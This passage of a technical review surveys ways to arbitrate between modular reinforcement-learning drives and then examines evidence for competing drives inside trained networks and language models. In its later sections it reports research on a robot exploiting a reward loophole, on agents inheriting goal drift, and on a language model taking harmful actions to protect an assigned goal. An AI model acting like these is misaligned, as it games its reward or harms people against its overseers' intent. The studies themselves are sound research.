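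Humphrys found that the switch learned a fairly obvious rule. If dirt was visible, it chose the dirt module, which could add a good deal to the global reward. Otherwise, if the plug was visible, it chose the plug module, which could add a little. Humphrys argued that the modules could have supplied this information from their own rewards, and designed W-learning to work without the global reward.

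### Arbi-Q

Simpkins and Isbell wanted the opposite trade. They accepted a global reward as the price of combining modules with unrelated units. Their method, Arbi-Q, puts into practice the "benevolent dictator" that Bhat and colleagues had proposed in response to the impossibility theorem. At each step:

1. The arbitrator chooses a module, usually the one with the highest learned value in the current state.
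2. That module chooses an action, usually its favourite but sometimes a random one.
3. The agent carries out the action.
4. The arbitrator uses the global reward to update the value of having chosen that module.
5. Every module uses its own reward to update its Q-value for the action, whether or not it was in control.

The arbitrator learns by Sarsa, and the designer can also train the modules beforehand and then freeze them.

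Arbi-Q can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, although Simpkins and Isbell conclude from the theorem that giving up non-dictatorship preserves the other four properties. Suppose obeying the Food module earns the most global reward in the rabbit's current state, so the rabbit forages. If the rabbit can also raid the wolf's den, Food will propose that instead. The arbitrator then learns that obeying Food ends badly and switches to the Safety module, so the rabbit flees. The option to raid the den has changed the rabbit's action from foraging to fleeing, even though the rabbit does not take it.

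Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q in Bunny World against GM-Sarsa, the sum rule with modules that learn by Sarsa. They judged both by a separate score, which gave 1 for eating, 0 for being caught and 0.5 for any other step. The arbitrator used the same score as its reward. They paused learning 100 times during each run to measure the average score per step.

With the original rewards, Arbi-Q and the sum rule reached similar scores. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten to imitate a module written by another author. The sum rule settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q learned equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

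Arbi-Q's steady score follows from its design, because multiplying a module's rewards doesn't change which action it prefers. The sum rule's lower score needs more care. These are the rewards for one step:

| Event | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum after rescaling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Caught | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

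The score is the original sum divided by 2.2, plus 0.5, so before the rescaling the sum rule's objective was equivalent to the score. In both, being caught subtracts as much as one meal adds. After the rescaling, being caught subtracts as much from the sum as ten meals add, so the agent presumably kept further from the wolf and ate less. That is a failure only if being caught really is no worse than missing one meal. The experiment shows that the global reward, not the modules' units, determines Arbi-Q's trade-off between food and safety, but it doesn't show that this trade-off is right.

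### Weights that change with the state

Gupta and colleagues kept the global reward but gave the arbitrator a finer choice. In their method, GRACIAS, the arbitrator observes the state and gives each module a weight wᵢ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses

the action a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

The arbitrator's reward is the global reward that follows its choice of weights. Equal weights give the sum rule, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the rest gives Arbi-Q. With weights in between, the agent can choose an action that no module ranks first. For example, if Safety's rewards were ten times larger, the arbitrator could give Safety a weight of 0.1 and the other modules a weight of 1, and the rabbit would graze.

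The scale of the modules' values doesn't affect Arbi-Q, but GRACIAS has to learn to correct for it. With the other two weights at 1, the rabbit grazes when Safety's weight is between about 0.014 and 0.4, so a random weight has a 39% chance of working. If Safety's rewards were a thousand times larger, the chance would be 0.4%.

Weighting the modules also rules out some compromises. Suppose one module values three actions at 10, 0 and 4, and another values them at 0, 10 and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two actions scores higher than the third. A rule that minimizes the worst regret across modules would choose the third.

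Each module in GRACIAS is a deep network that learns by a form of Q-learning, and so overestimates the reward it will get when it shares control. Gupta and colleagues accept this because Q-learning can reuse stored experience and because a module's values don't depend on what the arbitrator does. They rely on the arbitrator to compensate. The arbitrator's task changes as the modules learn, so Gupta and colleagues make the modules learn much faster than the arbitrator. They prove that the whole system then converges, under standard assumptions, if the modules store their values in tables. It may converge to a local optimum, where no small change to the arbitrator helps but a large one might.

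GRACIAS was tested on a version of Bunny World, on Racetrack (a task from Russell and Zimdars) and on the Atari game Qbert, with five runs of each method. When the modules' reward scales did not match, the sum rule settled on poor policies in all three. Arbi-Q learned slowly and also ended with poor policies. GRACIAS learned fastest and reached good policies. A single deep network trained on the global reward took longer but eventually did about as well as GRACIAS.

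When the scales did match, the sum rule learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first, because it has no weights to learn. It still failed to find a good policy in Qbert. Gupta and colleagues believe that the modules' importance in Qbert varies from state to state, so no fixed weights work. Fixed weights are enough in Bunny World, because the predator module gives equal value to all the moves that avoid immediate death, and the food module's values then determine which of those moves is chosen.

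Two choices by Gupta and colleagues made the sum rule look worse. They picked mismatched scales on which it did badly, so the results don't show how much a typical mismatch would matter. They also trained its modules with Q-learning instead of Sarsa, so overestimated values may explain part of the gap.

Arbi-Q's poor result in Bunny World is harder to reconcile with Simpkins and Isbell's result. Gupta and colleagues note that in their version the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly, so giving the food module control for even one step can be fatal, but the rabbit gets no food if that module never has control. They add that Arbi-Q was already orders of magnitude slower than GM-Sarsa in Simpkins and Isbell's own charts, which used different horizontal scales for the two methods.

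### Weights without a global reward

Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, tried to learn state-dependent weights from the modules' own rewards. Each module learns a second quantity, its decision value, which is the discounted sum of the absolute sizes of its future rewards:

Dᵢ(s) = average of |r₀| + γ|r₁| + γ²|r₂| + …

Each module has a signal that is high near anything the module is rewarded or punished for. The agent rescales this signal to between 0 and 1, using the module's own average and spread, and multiplies the module's range-normalised Q-values by the result before adding them to those of the other modules. The designer can also set a fixed priority for each module.

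Tajmajer's example is a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. The collision module values turning left, going straight and turning right at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the cleaning module values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives straight into the wall. If each module's values are first multiplied by a decision value, say 0.9 for collisions and 0.2 for cleaning, the totals become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9, and the robot turns right.

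A decision value measures how much reward or punishment is near, not how much the choice of action matters. If a module is about to receive a reward whatever the agent does, its decision value is high but its regret is zero.

Decision values gave mixed results. In a simulated cleaning task with equal priorities, the total reward per episode was −75.9 with decision values and −38.5 without them. Tajmajer also changed the priorities in nine ways after training. Relative to each method's total under equal priorities, the version with decision values did better in seven of the nine cases. But it had started with a lower total, and its actual total was higher in only four. Decision values helped most when cleaning had the highest priority. With priority on cleaning alone, the total was −293.3 with them and −543.4 without.

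### Attention over mixed modules

An arbitrator can ignore the modules' reward units if each module outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values. A module can then be a set of hand-written rules or a trained network. *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) gives every module a learned list of numbers called a key. A network turns the current state into a similar list, the query, and modules whose keys are closer to the query get more weight. Adding a module means adding a key and leaves the rest of the system in place.

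Agents of this kind often earn a bonus for varied behaviour, which helps them explore. Chiu and colleagues show mathematically that if some modules spread their probabilities more widely than others, the bonus can make the agent keep choosing the same one or few modules. This problem, which they call entropy imbalance, is much like that of scale. To reduce it, their method changes how it represents the outside modules' probabilities.

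*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) combined four kinds of module in small grid worlds: rules such as "do not step onto lava", a pre-trained skill for unlocking doors, a store of recorded behaviour, and a learner trained on the global reward. A selector network, also trained on the global reward, gives each module a probability. Under hard selection, the agent draws one module and follows it. Under soft selection, it averages the modules' action probabilities, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and draws an action from the average.

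Soft selection did much better. In a world where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, it earned 0.94 and hard selection earned 0.02. Wolf and Musolesi also added modules that acted at random. These are the average rewards over ten runs in a world with lava:

| Random modules added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft selection | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard selection | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
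| Chiu and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Soft selection was less steady in the larger key-and-door world, where three random modules reduced its reward from 0.94 to 0.57.

Drawing a module and then an action from it gives every action the same probability as drawing from the average of the modules' action distributions. The weakness of hard selection must therefore come from training, although Wolf and Musolesi attribute it to an inability to combine the modules' preferences. Under soft selection, a successful action raises the weight of every module that favoured it, while hard selection gets only noisy evidence about the one module it drew.

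For the same reason, soft selection does not find compromises. If the selector gave the rabbit's three modules equal weight, averaging their softmax probabilities from the earlier example would make the rabbit forage 33% of the time and graze only 14%, whereas multiplying them made it graze 98.8% of the time.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses learned weights of this kind. Its four controllers (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore) each output a proposed movement and a priority. An arbiter turns the priorities into weights with a softmax and uses them to average the movements. Training penalises spreading the weight evenly, which pushes the agent to rely on a few controllers at a time.

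*Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026) sorts its four controllers into a goal group and a safety group. The arbiter divides the weight between the groups, then within each group, and adds an adjustable term, δ, to the goal group's score. If the split within each group is also a softmax, then when δ is zero the two stages give the same weights as a single softmax over all four controllers. Raising δ by 1 multiplies the ratio of the goal group's weight to the safety group's by about 2.7. The grouping therefore allows one number to shift the balance between goals and safety, but it doesn't give the safety group a veto.

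### What the global reward has to supply

Simpkins and Isbell admit that it is not obvious how to write the arbitrator's reward. They suggest asking why the agent has its goals (the rabbit eats and avoids the wolf to live longer), or imagining the score in a video game. Writing this reward is still easier than adjusting every borrowed module, because the designer makes the trade-off in one place and the modules' authors don't need to know about it.

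But the global reward has to cover every goal that matters. If the designer adds a Rest module to an agent whose global reward counts only food and survival, the arbitrator will follow that module only when resting brings food or keeps the rabbit alive. To make rest count for its own sake, the designer has to change the global reward and retrain the arbitrator. This objection is theoretical, but it follows directly from what the arbitrator maximises.

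Reusing the modules themselves works in practice. GRACIAS learned faster when Gupta and colleagues gave it one module they had already trained than when it started from scratch. It also found a good policy when they trained all the modules in advance and only the arbitrator had to learn.

An arbitrator also learns from any mistake in the global reward. Humphrys's house robot exploited such a mistake by repeatedly moving in and out of its plug for points, although no arbitrator had learned from that reward directly. An arbitrator that did would have the same incentive, but it could exploit the loophole only if some module proposed the necessary actions. None of the experiments with Arbi-Q or GRACIAS tested a deliberately faulty global reward.

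A designer who has a good global reward could also train a single learner on it. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, that learner eventually did about as well as GRACIAS. The modules mainly sped up training, because each got a clearer signal about its own part of the task.

### When the arbitrator settles too early

An arbitrator that learns alongside its modules may favour whichever module performs well first. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured this in a car-racing game. The agent chose between two drivers, one that started from recordings of a mediocre human and one that learned from scratch. A learned selector settled on the first driver because it was better at the start. The second driver could eventually have become better than the first, but it rarely got control and so could not improve quickly.

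Two changes solved the problem, though neither was enough alone. Both drivers learned from every step, whichever was in control. A fixed formula replaced the learned selector and favoured the driver with the higher estimated value in the current state. The agent then reached the best scores after about 30,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for a learner without recordings.

Arbi-Q and GRACIAS already include the first change, since all their modules learn from every step. The second would not suit them. Rietz and colleagues can compare the drivers' values because both drivers have the same reward. With modules that have different rewards, the formula would be a softened version of following the module with the highest Q-value, and the values would again not be in comparable units. The experiment also doesn't show how often a learned arbitrator starves a module with its own goal.

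Sometimes the main fault lies in the modules rather than in the arbitrator's choices between them. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studies option-critic, a method that trains several sub-policies for one goal together with a router that chooses between them. In a small maze, a typical sub-policy had settled on a wrong action in about three fifths of the states because it had stopped exploring after its first apparent success. Adding sub-policies helped by reducing the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state from 59% to 4%, although it did not improve any individual sub-policy. The remaining errors came from the router, which sometimes chose a sub-policy that was wrong in that state when another was right.

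### Memory and learning time

Using modules saves much less memory if the arbitrator has to observe the full state. In Bunny World, Arbi-Q's arbitrator stores one value per module for each state, 31,250 in all. Together with the modules' own values, that is 58% of what a single learner stores. With a second wolf and a third module, it would be about 75%, and with as many modules as actions, there would be no saving.

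The memory saving was larger for the house robot, which had nine moves. Humphrys's figure of 9.6 million values for hierarchical Q-learning allows for eight modules. The five in the experiment would need 6 million, a little over half of what a single learner needs. An arbitrator can save more memory by observing only part of the state, provided that part is enough to predict the global reward.

With deep networks, a modular agent can be larger than a single learner. In Qbert, every GRACIAS module observes the whole screen, as the single learner does, and the arbitrator needs its own networks. Rietz and colleagues report that the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of drivers, because they train each one separately.

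Having more modules to choose from can also slow the agent even after training. When Liu and Jing kept the sub-policies exploring throughout training, an agent with one sub-policy needed 36.5 steps on average to reach the goal, while an agent with eight needed 85.0.

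## Competing drives inside a single trained network

In every agent described so far, a designer chose the modules. Most trained networks have no such division. A single network takes in an observation and produces an action, and training adjusts all of it at once. Training might still produce parts that work like modules, and if it does, the rules for sums, vetoes and bids could also describe these networks.

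### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values form as separate parts, which they call shards, and they expect something similar in networks trained by reinforcement learning. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards formed and certain contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around.

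Pope and Turner describe active shards as bidding for plans. A child's juice shard pushes for plans that the child expects to lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. Other shards push for other plans, so the chosen plan may be a compromise, and the child need not be maximising any single goal.

A bid of this kind, unlike a Q-value, pushes the agent towards whatever earned reward in the past, and it can stay strong in situations where the reward no longer follows.

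Because context activates shards, the same shard can have no effect on the action in some situations and determine it in others. Suppose the rabbit is a single network with shards for food, safety and rest. Their bids equal the Q-values in the original table, and the network adds them up after multiplying the safety shard's bids by its activation. As the wolf approaches and this activation rises, the rabbit forages, then grazes, then flees, just as it did when Safety's multiplier rose under the sum rule. Someone who tested this rabbit only in empty fields would conclude that it had no concern for safety.

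### The missing combination rule

Shard theory does not specify how a network combines the bids. If the bids equal the Q-values in the rabbit's table, the theory is compatible with adding them, which makes the rabbit graze, obeying the highest, which makes it forage, and negotiated W-learning, which makes it flee. *Shard Theory*, an introduction to the research programme, adds that sophisticated shards may play negotiation games with each other. The result would then also depend on a disagreement point. Without a fixed rule, the theory predicts few choices in advance, although it can explain almost any choice afterwards.

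The scale of the bids is also unspecified. Shards that formed under one reward need not share a unit. Training corrects the balance between them only in the situations it covers, where a poor trade-off earns less reward.

Walasek and Brown (2023) doubt that people have a common unit of value. They argue that people can compare options only relative to a particular goal, motive or state, and that models of choice should therefore rely on rankings and simple rules. Arrow's theorem would then limit how consistent one person's choices can be, just as it limits an arbitrator that counts votes.

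Shards in a trained network need not combine by the sum rule, because the network's earlier layers are not linear. The rule is a natural first guess because many networks end by computing a score for each action and turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If each shard added its own amount to those scores, the network would be following the sum rule.

### Whether the parts are separate, and whether they last

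An observer can describe almost any pattern of choices as the work of several shards with suitable bids. For that description to explain the choices, an experimenter should be able to change one shard's influence without changing the others. That may be impossible if the same neurons serve several goals.

Even if separate shards form, one may suppress the rest. A shard that often determines the action has more chances to earn reward and grow stronger. Something similar happened in Rietz and colleagues' racing game, where the driver that was better at the start kept the other from improving. Shards that could make binding deals might also merge into a single utility maximiser, as Wentworth and Lorell argue about committees.

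*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) instead considers networks that themselves search for actions that serve some objective, and assumes that the search is structured enough to make the objective coherent. It distinguishes this internal objective from the behavioural objective, which the network's behaviour appears to serve. The same distinction is needed for shards, because an agent that always serves one goal may have no other drives, or may have others that are always outweighed.

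### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for competing drives inside a 3.5-million-parameter network. Other researchers had trained it to steer a mouse through mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so training never required a choice between the cheese and the corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

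Mini and colleagues ran the network in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends on the maze, though much of it remains unexplained. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. A discounted Q-value would depend only on the number of steps, so cheese just behind a long wall would count as far away. The network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks, which fits a shard better than an accurate value function.

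About halfway through, the network's activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and replaced their contents with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often drew the mouse to the corresponding spot, even past real cheese.

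This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the drive toward the corner was still active. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they called the cheese vector. They made a top-right vector by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher up. They then added or subtracted these vectors in 100 mazes:

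| Change to the activations | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects without interference, which is good evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate.

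The one-way effects are harder to reconcile with a weighted sum. If the cheese vector controlled the weight on cheese, adding it should make the mouse go to the cheese more often. The result makes more sense if the vector carries the information that cheese is present, because removing that information would hide the cheese, while repeating it would change nothing. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as the network not seeing the cheese. The 11 channels may therefore record where the cheese is, while something else determines how strongly it attracts the mouse.

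The experiment also cannot identify the combination rule, because the fork has no third path that partly serves both goals. With two modules and two actions, the sum rule, negotiated W-learning and smallest worst regret all favour the module with the larger value gap. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, reports that the mouse only very rarely gets stuck away from both goals, so the rule, whatever it is, seldom produces the kind of paralysis seen in Pac-Boy.

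### One set of channels for several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, by a student at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with several targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. In a cross-shaped test maze without locks, it could go straight to any of the keys or the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

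In the later image-processing layers, the same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels, and their activity was highly correlated over time (0.956 and 0.931 on average in two layers). Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time.

Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each item. When the student set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test. The negative values therefore seem to mark places still worth visiting. The thesis describes them as suppressing later goals, which is hard to reconcile with this result because removing suppression should attract the agent to the three zeroed arms.

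The study supports the objection about separability, because this network has no separate part for the blue key that an experimenter could remove. But the agent's goals were stages of one task, always in the same order, so training gave the network little reason to develop competing drives. The study also involved only one game and one small network, and the large offsets may not reproduce how the agent normally changes targets.

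### Language models with two needs to balance

One drive can also appear to take over in a language model. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten trials of each. At every step the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective.

In one task, each model had to keep two levels near a target of 100 by choosing how much to add to each while both drifted at random. The model earned 1 point for every unit added, but at every step it lost 10 points per unit of deviation for any level more than 10 away from its target. Both models did well on a version with one level. With two, they often chose sensible amounts for a while and then drove one level far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for 41 steps, then began raising the second, which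 finished 227 above the target.

In a more extreme trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level was 10,984 above its target. Under the task's formula, that step earned 325 points for the units added and lost 109,840 for the excess.

The two levels were not competing, although this looks like dominance. The model could add any amount to each, and in the published part of that trial the first level stayed within 10 of its target. Adding up the stated rewards would not lead to this behaviour either, because each extra unit earned 1 point but immediately lost 10, with further losses at later steps. The steady increases of 5 suggest that the model was continuing a number pattern from its own history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation and list it among several possible causes.

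In a second task, the goals did compete. The model divided 10 units per step between two goals, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first goal. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. On the last step, the 10 units added about 0.9 points to the first goal and would have added 6.3 to the second, while the imbalance penalty was 460.

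An agent that gave the first goal strict priority would act the same way. However, the favoured goal varied between trials, and the goals were interchangeable labels, so training is unlikely to have given the models a drive towards any particular one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training on a weighted sum of several rewards may have taught the models to favour extremes. The rewards in this task already had diminishing returns, so a model that simply added them would still have balanced the goals. Any bias towards extremes would have to come from values the model had learned before the task.

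Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover once they had switched to one objective. An explicit hint about balancing helped substantially in the second task but did not prevent every failure. The study gives no overall failure rates, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present it as evidence about behaviour, not mechanisms. A follow-up plan, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, leaves the search for causes to future experiments.

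Newer models drift less from their goals, but earlier actions still influence them. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal of maximising profit under pressure to abandon it. When they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. This is easier to explain as the agents following the record of past actions than as a contest between drives.

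### Conflicting values inside language models

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether a model trades one value against another by addition. Their model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had to choose between doing something harmful to preserve a goal and refusing at the cost of losing it. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance and each harm a severity. They then predicted its choices from a formula of this form:

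log-odds of choosing harm = a + b × importance − c × severity

The formula explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it. It resembles the sum rule, and if it held everywhere, no harm would carry an absolute veto, because a sufficiently important goal could outweigh it. But the evidence comes entirely from the model's answers, and a network could produce the same pattern without separate parts for the goal and the harm.

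Jaipersaud and Creager also show how a low rate of harmful actions in a test can be mistaken for a veto. That rate is the probability that the model settles the conflict at all, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses harm. A rate of 10% could mean that the model refuses nine times out of ten, or that it settles the conflict in only a fifth of runs and chooses harm in half of those. In their simulated office tasks, low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never settled the conflict, not from refusals.

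Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked at the activations themselves. They studied ten values, including honesty, privacy and helpfulness, in five models. Their simplest version predicts which of two values a response will favour from

margin = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

Here z is a single number calculated from the model's activations, and λᵢ is a fixed number for value i. Che and Wu fitted these numbers on some pairs of values and tested them on pairs they had left out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in opposite directions along the predicted axis changed the balance between the two values, as judged by another model, by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Pushing them along random directions changed it by 3.2.

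The steering result shows that the axis affects behaviour, but not that ten drives compete along it. The predictions worked best when helpfulness or autonomy conflicted with a protective value such as privacy, and less well when two protective values conflicted. A single trade-off between doing what the user asks and protecting someone could account for much of this pattern. Che and Wu write that finding the model's own mechanism will require further causal tests.

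*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports more separation between values. It identifies attention heads (which pass information between positions in a text) that are selectively responsible for individual values, and adjusts them to change the model's behavior. But conflicts built for an experiment may be easier to locate than natural ones. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found this for contradictory facts stored in a model. Their interventions worked much less well on facts about real-world entities.

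*When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of an internal contest. In the experiment, a model makes decisions for one client while its memory still holds a competitor's goals. Deleting the stored traces of the competitor's goals shifted the model's choices towards the current client, and deleting those of the current client's goals shifted them away. Deleting the same amount of other information about the competitor had a smaller effect, so the shift was not just due to memory damage. Both sets of goals were therefore influencing the decision in opposite directions. However, the goals came from the model's input text, so the experiment does not show that training itself produces rival drives.
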